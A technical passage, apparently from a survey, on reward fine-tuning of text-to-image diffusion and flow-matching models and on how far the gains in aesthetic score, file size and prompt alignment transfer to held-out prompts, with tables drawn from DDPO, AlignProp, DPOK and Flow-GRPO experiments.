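Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX use flow matching, which mixes the image $x_0$ and noise $\epsilon$ along a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$, with $t$ between 0 and 1. The network predicts the velocity $v = \epsilon - x_0$ instead of the noise. The methods that use backpropagation need little adaptation. Clark and colleagues note that DRaFT works with any differentiable sampler, and the clean-image estimate that ReFL needs is $x_t - t\,v_\theta$.

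Policy gradients are harder to transfer, because flow-matching samplers normally add no noise and so define no step probabilities. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, both from 2025, put the noise back. They rely on a known equivalence, which Ding and Jin set out for diffusion models, between a deterministic and a random way of sampling:

$$dx = \left[f - \tfrac{1}{2}g^2\,\nabla\log p_t(x)\right]dt \qquad\text{and}\qquad dx = \left[f - g^2\,\nabla\log p_t(x)\right]dt + g\,d\bar{w}$$

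Here $f$ is the drift, $g$ is the strength of the noise and $d\bar{w}$ is a small random increment. Both equations produce the same distribution of latents at every time $t$. Computing the gradient $\nabla\log p_t(x)$ takes no extra network, because for the straight-line mixture it equals $-(x + (1-t)v)/t$. Each step of the random version is a draw from a Gaussian, so the DDPO formula applies again.

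GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is an algorithm from language-model training. The model generates a group of images for one prompt, and GRPO normalises their rewards using the group's mean and standard deviation instead of the running statistics that DDPO keeps for each prompt. This suits large prompt collections, where a prompt may come up only once. Flow-GRPO also includes a KL penalty like the one in DPOK.

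DiffusionNFT, another method of 2025, does without step probabilities altogether. Like RWR, it adds noise to finished images and trains on them with the pretraining type of loss, but it also learns from the bad ones:

$$r\,\lVert v^{+}_\theta - v\rVert^2 + (1-r)\,\lVert v^{-}_\theta - v\rVert^2, \qquad v^{\pm}_\theta = (1 \mp \beta)\,v_{\text{old}} \pm \beta\,v_\theta$$

The reward $r$ is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $v_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction of the model that generated the images. The current prediction has a minus sign in $v^{-}_\theta$, so fitting a bad image pushes $v_\theta$ away from it, whereas RWR can only give such an image a small weight. The loss uses only finished images, so any sampler can produce them, including a noise-free one.

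### How many images each method needs

Backpropagation is much more efficient than a policy gradient because it uses how the reward would change with every pixel value, while a policy gradient uses only one number per image. Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT maximised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, and Prabhudesai and colleagues report an advantage of about 25 times for AlignProp. On four identical processors, AlignProp reached an HPSv2 score of 2.8 in 48 minutes and DDPO in about 23 hours.

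The two ratios come from different rewards and different target scores, so they can't be used to rank DRaFT above AlignProp. The target of 2.8 was also modest, because the pretrained model already averaged 2.74 on the fine-tuning prompts. Clark and colleagues found that DRaFT-LV was about twice as fast as ReFL, another backpropagation method.

This speed requires a reward with a usable gradient, which file size lacks. Clark and colleagues instead used a compression distance, which required a differentiable version of JPEG, and Prabhudesai and colleagues trained a CLIP model to imitate the file-size reward. The LLaVA reward is better suited to DDPO because it passes through written text.

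Universal guidance and DOODL also use a reward's gradient, but without training the generator. Universal guidance applies the gradient during sampling, and DOODL uses it to adjust the starting noise of each image. Both must repeat this computation for every image. Black and colleagues measured almost two minutes per image for universal guidance, against four seconds for a fine-tuned model, and Clark and colleagues found DOODL about 60 times slower than normal sampling. Fine-tuning does its extra computation once, during training, and the changed weights then apply to any prompt.

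The table gives the main settings of the 2023 experiments. The image counts for DRaFT are calculated from the batch size and the number of updates, and do not include the extra noisy copies in DRaFT-LV.

| Method | Reward gradient needed? | Denoising steps trained through | Regulariser | Weights trained | Images scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWR | No | None; ordinary denoising loss on finished images | None | All of the UNet | 10,000 per round, about 50,000 in total |
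| DDPO | No | All 50, each as a separate decision | None towards the pretrained model; clipping limits each update | All of the UNet | About 50,000 |
| DPOK | No | All, each as a separate decision | KL penalty summed over steps | LoRA | 20,000 for one prompt, 50,000 for many |
| ReFL | Yes | 1, chosen from the last 10 of 40 | Pretraining loss | Original weights | One epoch on 20,000 samples |
| DRaFT | Yes | 50, $K$ or 1 | Weight decay; KL penalty optional | LoRA | 8,000 (45 animals) or 160,000 (large prompt sets) |
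| AlignProp | Yes | 0 to 50, at random | Random truncation; early stopping for the aesthetic reward | LoRA | 100 epochs on the training prompts |

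## Aesthetic quality and file size on new animals and everyday objects

Neither the aesthetic score nor file size depends on the prompt, so researchers can score pictures of a fox, a badger and a toaster by the same rule and compare the gains. For the aesthetic score, Black and colleagues tested DDPO on new animals and everyday objects in 2023, and Prabhudesai and colleagues tested AlignProp, DDPO and RWR on new animals only the same year. For file size, the only evidence is sample images, without held-out scores.

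### DDPO on 38 new animals and 50 objects

For the aesthetic test, Black and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 45 prompts, each consisting only of the name of a common animal. The animals are varied, including a shark, an ant, a lizard, a chicken, a dog and a bear, so many new animals have a fairly close relative in the list. During training, the researchers tracked the average score on these 45 prompts, on 38 other animals and on 50 everyday objects.

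Transfer was strong to new animals and weaker to everyday objects such as toasters and chairs. On their project page, Black and colleagues write that the model generalises to objects "to a slightly lesser extent", and they show images of both groups before and after fine-tuning. They plotted the scores as curves, which show the order of the three prompt sets but not exactly how much of the gain was retained. Objects may start from a lower score than animals, so a lower final score would not by itself show weaker transfer.

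Black and colleagues compare this with the finding that language models fine-tuned on instructions only in English often improve in other languages. The comparison is fair in at least one respect, because a language model's pretraining data also includes those other languages.

### The fault in DDPO's aesthetic scorer

In a September 2023 blog post, Black attributes the bug behind DDPO's original aesthetic results to a combination of Google's TPU processors, floating-point formats (the ways a computer stores fractions) and the CLIP image encoder. The LAION predictor's only input is an image's CLIP vector, so an error in that vector leads to a wrong score even if the predictor itself works correctly, and DDPO then maximises that wrong score. Training can look normal while this happens, because a policy gradient uses only the reward's value.

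The corrected score, 7.4 after 50,000 images, comes from a rerun by Black for Clark and colleagues. Two other groups got similar scores with DDPO on animal prompts. Prabhudesai and colleagues reached 7.18 with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking* (2025) reports 7.06 with Stable Diffusion 2.1. The agreement is only rough because the base models differ, and probably the lengths of training too, but a score slightly above 7 seems typical for DDPO.

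The rerun that Clark and colleagues report covers the fine-tuning prompts but not the 38 animals or 50 objects. If the held-out curves also came from the faulty code, their scores can't be compared with those in other papers. Comparisons between the three prompt sets are more reliable, provided the same scorer rated all three. Fine-tuning on 45 animals also raised that scorer's ratings for other animals and, to a lesser degree, for objects, whatever the scorer was measuring.

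The fine-tuned model in the blog post tends towards minimalist black-and-white line drawings. Black presents these as the kind of image that the LAION predictor prefers, but adds the note about the fault at that point. The style may therefore reflect the predictor's preferences, the fault, or both.

### AlignProp's animal split

Prabhudesai and colleagues report their scores as numbers, so retained gains can be calculated. They trained AlignProp, DDPO and RWR on the aesthetic reward for 100 epochs, starting from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and scored each model on the fine-tuning animals and on a separate set of animals. In the table, the first two columns of numbers are theirs and the other three are calculated from them.

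| Model | Fine-tuning animals | Held-out animals | Gain, fine-tuning | Gain, held-out | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 5.73 | 5.64 | | | |
| RWR | 6.21 | 6.04 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| DDPO | 7.18 | 6.82 | 1.45 | 1.18 | 0.81 |
| AlignProp | 8.94 | 8.71 | 3.21 | 3.07 | 0.96 |

All three methods kept at least four-fifths of their gain. The DDPO row is a second, independent sign that DDPO transfers well to new animals. The scoring fault probably doesn't affect this row, because Prabhudesai and colleagues used the later PyTorch version of the code and their result is close to the corrected one.

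The pretrained model scored 0.09 points lower on the held-out animals than on the fine-tuning animals. This small difference matters when gains are also small. Using 5.73 as the starting score for both sets would lower RWR's retained gain from 0.83 to 0.65 and DDPO's from 0.81 to 0.75, but AlignProp's only from 0.96 to 0.93.

#### How precise the ratios are

The table in the AlignProp paper has no error bars, and some details of the test are unclear. Prabhudesai and colleagues write that they used 50 animals to mirror DDPO's training set, but DDPO's list has 45. In one place they describe the test animals as a new set, and in another they describe splitting the class names into training and test sets. Neither description gives the number of test animals.

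An error of 0.05 points in the held-out gain would shift the retained-gain ratio by about 0.10 for RWR, about 0.03 for DDPO and less than 0.02 for AlignProp. The difference between RWR (0.83) and DDPO (0.81) is meaningless because rounding the scores to two decimals could account for it.

AlignProp's lead is harder to dismiss as noise. DDPO would need a held-out score of about 7.03, instead of 6.82, to match AlignProp's ratio. Random variation between images is unlikely to shift an average over many pictures by 0.21, but the choice of test animals or the luck of a single training run might.

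Even if the difference is real, reward backpropagation may not transfer better than a policy gradient. After the same 100 epochs, AlignProp had gained more than twice as much as DDPO on the fine-tuning animals, and the retained gain may change with further training. A fairer comparison would use the held-out score of an earlier AlignProp checkpoint that scored about 7.18 on the fine-tuning animals.

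#### Why a ratio near 1 can mislead

Suppose a model ignored the prompt altogether and always drew the same picture, with an aesthetic score of 8.94. Its retained gain would be

$$\frac{8.94 - 5.64}{8.94 - 5.73} \approx 1.03$$

which is better than AlignProp's. An image-only reward can't penalise this, so total diversity collapse looks like perfect transfer.

This is a realistic possibility with this reward. When Clark and colleagues compared several methods on the 45 animals, the images improved at first and then became very similar to one another. Prabhudesai and colleagues took precautions against collapse and show samples of new animals from each method. These samples are better evidence than the ratio that the model still follows the prompt, but a handful of pictures can't show how much variety remains across the whole test set.

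#### Compared with simpler methods

One way to raise the aesthetic score on any subject without fine-tuning is to generate several images and keep the best. Clark and colleagues used the best of 16 as a baseline for preference scores, and we can roughly estimate the gain for the aesthetic score too. Black and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 for 50 pictures of a wolf, which implies that the scores of single images have a standard deviation of about 0.2. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of nearly 0.4 points.

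RWR's gain on held-out animals was 0.40, about what this simple selection would achieve. DDPO's gain was roughly three times as large and AlignProp's roughly eight times. The estimate for selection assumes that other animals vary as much as wolves. Selection also requires generating 16 images for every one kept, whereas a fine-tuned model needs to generate only one.

Another alternative is to improve the prompt. Clark and colleagues, with access to the reward, searched for wording that raised the aesthetic score. The best they found was "A stunning beautiful oil painting of a …, cinematic lighting, golden hour light". A user can fill the gap with an object such as "toaster" or an animal such as "horse". Using this template as a baseline would make a test on everyday objects more informative, because it would show whether fine-tuning improves images of objects in ways that the added wording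 does not.

### Later experiments with the same animals

Researchers still used the animal prompts in 2025 and 2026, mostly to compare how fast different methods raise the reward. In *DiffExp*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2025) also included a held-out test closely modelled on DDPO's. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LoRA on the 45 animal names, using either DDPO or AlignProp, and tested whether more varied training images would help.

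They added variety in two ways. The first was to set the guidance weight very low during the early denoising steps and return it to a normal value (5.0 or 7.5) for the later ones. The second was to emphasise a random word of the prompt by changing its vector $c_i$:

$$c_i \leftarrow c_\varnothing + w\,(c_i - c_\varnothing), \qquad w \sim \text{Uniform}(1,\, 1.2)$$

where $c_\varnothing$ is the corresponding vector for an empty prompt. This could plausibly help with transfer as well as speed, since the network sees a small range of text vectors around each animal name instead of a single fixed input.

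With these changes, both DDPO and AlignProp needed about 20% fewer images to reach the same reward on the fine-tuning prompts. Chae and colleagues ran the held-out test on new animal names, generating ten images per name at each checkpoint and plotting the average score. They turned off the extra variety for these measurements, so the guidance weight stayed constant.

Ten images per name is enough for this purpose. If single images vary as much as the wolf pictures did, the standard error is about 0.07 for one animal's average and about 0.01 for the average over a list as long as DDPO's 38 animals. Adding animals or repeating the training run would reduce the remaining uncertainty more than adding images would.

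*Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking*, the source of the DDPO score of 7.06, tested its own method on the animals used in training. The method raised the aesthetic score of Stable Diffusion 2.1, a newer base model, from 5.95 to 7.60, a gain of 1.65 compared with 1.11 for DDPO. For prompts outside the training set, the paper provides sample images, which it describes as natural and beautiful. The images suggest that the model still worked on other prompts, but neither they nor the scores show how much of the aesthetic gain it retained on them.

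Two papers from 2026 use the animal prompts alongside larger collections. *Do Less, Achieve More*, which examines whether fine-tuning has to optimise every denoising step, includes them for consistency with earlier research. It evaluates its models on several measures besides the training reward, including ImageReward and two measures of diversity. These can reveal over-optimisation but don't test performance on new prompts.

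*PAST* (2026) extends the range of models to Stable Diffusion 3.5, a flow-matching model. It states that the primary criterion for this kind of reinforcement-learning method is "its ability to efficiently improve the target reward score". It therefore reports the hours a method needs to reach an aesthetic score of 6 and the score after 20,000 training samples. By that criterion, a method that improved only the fine-tuning prompts would do as well as one that improved every prompt.

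### File size

DDPO, DRaFT and AlignProp all have versions fine-tuned on a compression reward. None of the three papers gives file sizes for held-out prompts, so the retained gain can't be calculated for either smaller or larger files. The 2023 measurements therefore don't show whether these effects carry over to everyday objects such as a toaster.

Black and colleagues show images of nine animals before and after fine-tuning on file size, generated from the same starting noise, and the change is obvious. But the generalisation results in their paper, project page and blog post cover only aesthetic quality and agreement with the prompt. The file-size models appear again only as examples of over-optimisation.

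The file-size models could also have been tested on the 50 everyday objects from the aesthetic test. But they trained on 398 animal categories (more than a hundred of them dog breeds) instead of the 45 used for the aesthetic models, so comparing the two rewards would require new training runs. Otherwise, if the file-size model did better on objects than the aesthetic model, the reason could be either the reward or the longer list of prompts.

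#### Compression in DRaFT and AlignProp

JPEG divides an image into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine wave patterns, and stores the fine patterns less precisely. A plain wall needs almost no fine patterns, so it compresses better than grass or fur, which need many.

For their compression distance, Clark and colleagues fixed the compression ratio at 4 and measured how much the picture suffered:

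$$r(x_0) = -\lVert x_0 - d(c(x_0))\rVert^2$$

Here $c$, which is unrelated to the prompt, compresses the image and $d$ decompresses it. Compression barely changes a simple picture, so its score is close to zero. A detailed picture loses more and scores lower. Reversing the sign rewards pictures that compress badly.

The model that Clark and colleagues trained for compressibility drew subjects with little fine detail on single-colour backgrounds. The model trained with the reversed reward filled both subject and background with fine detail. An over-optimised example shows an octopus with more than eight arms. It is unclear whether this shows transfer to a new animal, because Clark and colleagues don't state which prompts they used for the compression rewards. The octopus isn't among DDPO's 45 animals, but it may have been a fine-tuning prompt.

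Prabhudesai and colleagues used their compression model for a different purpose. They averaged its LoRA weights with those of the aesthetic model:

$$\theta_{\text{mix}} = \alpha\,\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_2$$

An equal mixture ($\alpha = 0.5$) gave the highest combined reward. This shows that one model can combine both changes, but not whether they carry over to new subjects.

That test should measure the real file size, which is easy to do once training is over, rather than the CLIP-based approximation used as the reward. A generator can learn to exploit the approximation's errors, and those errors may differ between animals and objects.

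Compressibility may transfer well to new prompts, because a plain background reduces file size whether the subject is a fox or a toaster, and the model can draw plain backgrounds for both. Fine texture might transfer just as easily when the model is rewarded for larger files. So far this is a guess based on pictures of what the models changed, and measuring file sizes on held-out prompts could prove it wrong.

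#### What a file-size test would have to measure

The retained gain can mislead when the reward is for smaller files, because a file can't shrink below a certain minimum. In a hypothetical example, fine-tuning reduces pictures of animals from 100 to 20 kilobytes and pictures of objects from 60 to 20. Both groups end at the same size, but the retained gain is 40 / 80 = 0.5, which makes it look as if half of the effect was lost. The pictures of objects started smaller only because the pretrained model drew them more simply. Reporting file sizes before and after fine-tuning for both groups would avoid this confusion.

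A blank image compresses to nearly the smallest possible file, so a model trained to produce small files would appear to generalize extremely well to new prompts even if it had stopped drawing anything. This failure can't be told apart from a clean picture of a toaster on a white background by file size alone, so an image classifier or a person also needs to check that the toaster is there.

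## Prompt alignment on new activities, colours, counts and combinations

A model can raise its aesthetic score or reduce the file size of its images by making much the same change to every picture, but it can hardly improve prompt alignment that way. In 2023, the evidence that better alignment carries over to held-out prompts was almost all sample images. Researchers published scored tests in 2025 and 2026, mostly on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), a flow-matching model.

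### Animals doing human activities

To test prompt alignment, Black and colleagues combined the 45 animals from the aesthetic test with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. They used DDPO to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the resulting 135 prompts. The reward was the BERTScore between the prompt and LLaVA's description of the image.

The images matched the prompts much better as training progressed. The scores also rose, but less noticeably, because a small difference in BERTScore can correspond to a large difference in relevance.

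The pretrained model never succeeded at some of these prompts, including "a dolphin riding a bike". A policy gradient learns from differences in reward between images, so a prompt that only produces failures gives it little to reinforce. Black and colleagues argue that the dolphin prompt would probably never have improved if they had trained on it alone. They attribute its improvement to what the model learned from the other prompts, which included dogs and bears on bikes.

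The argument is plausible but incomplete, because BERTScore gives partial credit. If LLaVA describes one failed image as a dolphin next to a bicycle and another as a dolphin in the sea, the first gets a higher reward and DDPO reinforces it. Training on the dolphin prompt alone might therefore have made slow progress. Black and colleagues don't report that run, though it would be the obvious control.

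The dolphin prompt was one of the fine-tuning prompts, so it is evidence that the model shares what it learns between training prompts, but weaker evidence about prompts outside the list. For prompts outside the list, Black and colleagues show images for "a capybara washing dishes" and "a duck taking an exam". They conclude that the effect of fine-tuning extends to new animals (the capybara) and even to new activities (taking an exam).

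This held-out evidence consists of sample images without scores. The paper's held-out curves cover only the aesthetic reward, so the retained gain for alignment can't be calculated. A change in style may also explain the duck result. Fine-tuning made nearly all the images more cartoon-like, and a duck taking an exam may be easier to draw as a cartoon than as a photograph. Prompting the pretrained model with "a cartoon of a duck taking an exam" would be a useful baseline.

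Clark and colleagues give a rough success rate for a similar prompt. They trained a large-scale DRaFT-LV model for twice as long as their other models, on prompts from the HPDv2 collection, with a weighted sum of three rewards:

$$r = 10\,r_{\text{PickScore}} + 2\,r_{\text{HPSv2}} + 0.05\,r_{\text{aesthetic}}$$

The three rewards have very different weights because their gradients differ greatly in size. The fine-tuned model almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" faithfully, while the pretrained model did so less than half the time. Clark and colleagues attribute such improvements to PickScore and HPSv2, which both compare the image with the prompt.

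DDPO's experiment used this prompt for fine-tuning, whereas the DRaFT model was trained on a large, broad collection of prompts unrelated to that list. The result therefore suggests transfer, although a collection that large may contain similar prompts. It is also a single example that the researchers picked, and an easier one than the dolphin, since the pretrained model already produced it correctly fairly often.

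### One model for each colour, count or place

Fan and colleagues tried the smallest possible fine-tuning set, a single prompt. They used DPOK to train four separate models from Stable Diffusion 1.5, with ImageReward as the reward. They then gave each model an unseen prompt with a different object:

| Skill | Fine-tuning prompt | Unseen prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | A green colored rabbit | A green colored cat |
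| Combination | A cat and a dog | A cat and a cup |
| Count | Four wolves in the park | Four birds in the park |
| Location | A dog on the moon | A lion on the moon |

On the fine-tuning prompts, DPOK corrected some typical mistakes of the original model, such as a green background behind the rabbit or an astronaut in place of the dog. Fan and colleagues report that the fine-tuned models, including those trained with the supervised method, also matched several unseen prompts better than the original model did. The effect therefore doesn't seem to depend on a policy gradient. But the evidence is again sample images. They scored 50 images per model for the fine-tuning prompts and none for the unseen ones.

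Each of the four unseen prompts repeats something the model was rewarded for drawing. A model that had learned to paint every animal green would do well on "A green colored cat", and a model that always drew four animals would do well on "Four birds in the park". Prompts for a white cat or two birds would show whether the model still follows the words for colour and number. With only one fine-tuning prompt, the model can't learn from the reward whether to follow those words or always draw the same colour or number.

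The reward was also more accurate for some skills than others. Fan and colleagues found that ImageReward agreed with human labellers about which image was better for 86% of the pairs that tested colour and about 80% of those that tested location or combinations, but only 74% of those that tested counts. A poor counting reward can be worse than a noisy one if training exploits its errors. Models trained with DDPO exploited the LLaVA reward by writing a number into the picture.

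Fan and colleagues also trained on many prompts at once, using 104 prompts from MS-COCO in one run and 183 from DrawBench, a benchmark of varied prompts, in another:

| Prompts | ImageReward before | ImageReward after | Aesthetic score before | Aesthetic score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO (104) | 0.22 | 0.55 | 5.39 | 5.43 |
| DrawBench (183) | 0.13 | 0.58 | 5.31 | 5.35 |

Fan and colleagues measured these scores on the fine-tuning prompts, although MS-COCO and DrawBench usually serve as test sets. They generated 30 images per prompt and report totals of 3,120 and 5,490 images, or 104 and 183 prompts. The table therefore shows that DPOK can improve results on more than a hundred prompts together without lowering the aesthetic score, but it does not test transfer to new prompts. Running the MS-COCO model on the DrawBench prompts, and the DrawBench model on the MS-COCO prompts, would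 have tested this with little extra work.

### Held-out objects on GenEval

Later researchers often replaced learned alignment rewards with rules that a program can check. GenEval is a benchmark of 553 short prompts, such as "a photo of a bench left of a bear", built from templates and 80 classes of everyday objects. An object detector locates the objects in each image, and the rules check their number, colour and position.

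Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, fine-tuned SD3.5-M on prompts generated from the same templates. For counting, they used the reward

$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|}{N_{\text{ref}}}$$

where $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of objects in the prompt and $N_{\text{gen}}$ the number in the image. Three giraffes instead of four earn 0.75. For colours and positions, an image gets part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest for the right colour or arrangement. Position prompts made up 41% of the training mix and counting prompts 29%, because the pretrained model was weak at both.

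The GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95. Liu and colleagues removed the test prompts from the training set, along with versions that only swapped the order of the objects. The held-out test prompts still use the same objects and templates as the training prompts, so only the combinations are new.

For a harder test, Liu and colleagues trained a model on 60 of the object classes and tested it on the other 20. The table compares this with the main result. The last column is the gain on held-out objects divided by the gain in the main test. This ratio only approximates the retained gain, because the two gains come from different models.

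| Skill | Main test, before | Main test, after | Held-out objects, before | Held-out objects, after | Ratio of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Colours | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Attribute binding | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
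| Overall | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The ratio for single objects would be meaningless because the pretrained model had almost no room to improve. Among the other skills, counting and position transferred least, although about three-quarters of the gain carried over. Attribute binding, which means giving each of two objects its own colour, had the lowest final score on held-out objects and the lowest score in the main test, so the skill is hard whichever objects the prompt names.

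Training length may explain part of the loss on position. *TempFlow-GRPO* (2025), which presents a faster variant of Flow-GRPO, reports that between 3,800 and 5,600 training steps, Flow-GRPO's score rose from 0.83 to 0.99 on position and from 0.78 to 0.86 on attribute binding, but by only 0.03 on two-object prompts. If the run with 60 classes was shorter than the main one, its position score of 0.84 would be lower for that reason alone.

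Flow-GRPO's approach also works with FUDOKI, a model that builds images from discrete tokens instead of a continuous latent. *dFlowGRPO* (Wan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the approach to this model and raised its GenEval score from 0.61 to 0.93.

### Larger counts and a different benchmark

Liu and colleagues also trained a model to draw two, three or four objects and then tested it on prompts for five or six. Accuracy on these prompts rose from 0.13 to 0.48. Training had never rewarded it for drawing five or six objects, so it had clearly learned something about number in general. But this was the weakest held-out result in their GenEval tests, and more than half of the images had the wrong count.

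This weakness is clearer in the share of errors eliminated than in the gains. The model asked for five and six objects eliminated only 40% of the pretrained model's counting errors, while the main model eliminated 90% on GenEval's own counting prompts. Their gains were closer, at 0.35 and 0.45, because the main model had almost reached the maximum score of 1 and could gain little more.

T2I-CompBench++ is a separate benchmark whose objects and relations differ substantially from GenEval's. Liu and colleagues tested the main Flow-GRPO model on it without further training:

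| Skill | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.799 | 0.838 | +0.039 |
| Shape | 0.567 | 0.613 | +0.046 |
| Texture | 0.734 | 0.724 | −0.010 |
| 2D spatial relations | 0.285 | 0.545 | +0.260 |
| 3D spatial relations | 0.374 | 0.447 | +0.073 |
| Number | 0.593 | 0.675 | +0.083 |
| Non-spatial relations | 0.315 | 0.320 | +0.005 |

Relations such as left and right, which were rewarded directly in training, improved the most. Relations in depth, such as one object behind another, improved much less. Shape improved and texture became slightly worse, although neither was rewarded. The benchmark scores different skills in different ways, so small differences between rows mean little.

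Non-spatial relations include actions such as holding or watching something, so they are the closest match to DDPO's activities. Scores on them barely improved, but the measure may be too insensitive to show a difference, since three quite different models, SD3.5-M, FLUX.1 Dev and Janus-Pro-7B, all score within 0.002 of one another on it.

*Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) reports a clearer result for actions. It fine-tuned FLUX.1 Dev with a method called DisCo, using rewards that included object counts and human preference, and tested it on GenEval2, a newer benchmark that covers verbs. The score for verbs rose more than for any other skill, from 19.0 to 27.2, but was still the lowest by a wide margin. Counting rose from 53.9 to 58.7 and position from 41.5 to 45.1, while attributes barely changed, from 67.2 to 66.9.

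### Can fine-tuning add a skill?

The dolphin prompt suggested that fine-tuning can teach a model to draw things that it never drew before. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, tested this on the 553 GenEval prompts, none of which Flow-GRPO had used in training. They generated 32 images per prompt with SD3.5-M and 32 with the released Flow-GRPO model, from the same starting noise. They then calculated pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ images is correct. If $m$ of $n$ images are correct, the estimate is

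$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. Pass@32 is the share of prompts that the model gets right at least once in 32 attempts.

Zhang and Liu distinguish two kinds of improvement. Sharpening means the model more reliably produces images it already produced some of the time, so pass@1 rises while pass@32 hardly changes. Unlocking means the model solves prompts it previously failed on every attempt. The last column below gives the number of attempts the pretrained model needs to match a single attempt by the fine-tuned one.

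| Skill | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@32 before | Pass@32 after | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.84 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 |
| Two objects | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 10 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 8 |
| Colours | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 5 |
| Position | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 1.00 | More than 128 |
| Attribute binding | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 8 |

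These scores are lower than those of Liu and colleagues because Zhang and Liu accept only exact counts, whereas GenEval's official rule also accepts extra objects.

In the first four rows, the improvement is nearly all sharpening. A user with access to the object detector could get most of it without fine-tuning by generating several images and keeping one that passes. Choosing among eight images recovers 90% of the combined gain on the skills other than position, but only 41% of the gain on position.

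The pretrained model failed all 32 attempts at 31 of the 100 position prompts, including ordinary ones such as "a cup left of an umbrella". The fine-tuned model solved all 31, with an average success rate of 93%. To find out what had changed, Zhang and Liu generated 128 images for each of these prompts with the pretrained model. It drew both objects in 28% of the images, but arranged them correctly in only 5% of those. When the fine-tuned model drew both objects, it arranged them correctly 98% of the time.

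This is stronger evidence than the dolphin example because the prompts are held out and the results are scored. Whether a prompt counts as "never solved" still depends on the number of attempts. With 128 images per prompt, the pretrained model succeeded at least once on 20 of the 31 prompts. The fine-tuned model's success rate on the other 11 was 92%.

Attribute binding improved less. The pretrained model failed every attempt at ten of its prompts, and the fine-tuned model solved those ten only 24% of the time on average. It never solved "a black kite and a green bear", because it drew the kite as a bird of prey. Some colour prompts failed for a similar reason. Both models drew "a purple bear" as a toy, which the detector classifies as a teddy bear, and "a brown orange" came out orange.

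These failures depend on the meaning of a single word, so training on other prompts may not help, though training on the prompt itself can. Fan and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 tended to draw whiskey for the prompt "Four roses", which is also a brand name. After they fine-tuned the model on that prompt, it drew flowers, and the ImageReward score rose from −0.52 to 1.12.

The toy bear also shows a limitation of the test. The same detector supplied the reward and scored the test images, so fine-tuning rewarded images that satisfied the detector, even when the detector was wrong. Zhang and Liu did not add a human evaluation. The gains on T2I-CompBench++ are reassuring because that benchmark tests other objects and relations.

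### Practice with the objects

Zhang and Liu also trained their own models to see when a skill transfers to objects absent from training. They used 60 object classes and held out 20, as Liu and colleagues had done. They trained one model only on position prompts and tested it at several points on prompts with either two familiar objects or two held-out ones. Both sets of scores come from the same model, so they give a true retained gain, calculated here in the last column.

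| Training images | Success rate, familiar objects | Success rate, held-out objects | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | |
| 26,000 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 1.1 |
| 44,000 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 64,000 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.6 |
| 78,000 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| 95,000 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.7 |

At 26,000 images, prompts with familiar objects and prompts with held-out objects showed the same small gain. After that, held-out objects fell behind, especially on prompts that the pretrained model had never solved. By the end of training, the model solved these prompts 41% of the time with familiar objects and 13% of the time with held-out ones.

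The held-out objects were not much harder in themselves: the released Flow-GRPO model, which had trained on all 80 classes, did nearly as well on them as on the others. But Zhang and Liu trained only once, and the groups contain only 59 and 49 prompts, so another training run might give a somewhat different gap.

Nine of the prompts paired two objects that had both appeared in training, but not in that combination. At 78,000 images, the success rate on these prompts was 0.53, the same as on the fifty training prompts. A test that holds out only combinations can therefore make transfer look much better than a test that holds out objects.

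It is unclear whether the success rate on held-out objects eventually matches the rate on training objects. Both rates hardly improved over the last 17,000 images, and the run ended far below the released model's success rate of 0.94. Liu and colleagues got a position score of 0.84 on held-out objects, so much more transfer is possible, but that score is still below the 0.99 in their main test.

New combinations are not always this easy. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) trained models on images and captions, without a reward, and kept certain pairs of objects from appearing together in training. Accuracy on these held-out pairs dropped quickly as more pairs were held out, while accuracy on the pairs seen in training stayed high. The variety of combinations in training may therefore matter as much as the variety of objects. Zhang and Liu's position run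 had 10,777 distinct prompts, which probably helped.

The same researchers also fine-tuned on a small set of captioned images for counting and spatial relations. Spatial relations improved steadily, but counting remained unstable and often wrong. Flow-GRPO's counting score rose much more reliably, perhaps because its reward checks the number of objects directly, but the base models and the amount of training differ too much to be sure that this is the reason.

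### Writing new text

For text rendering, the held-out part of the prompt is the text that should appear in the picture. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write 20,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts, each asking for a sign with particular words on it. A program reads the text in the image and computes

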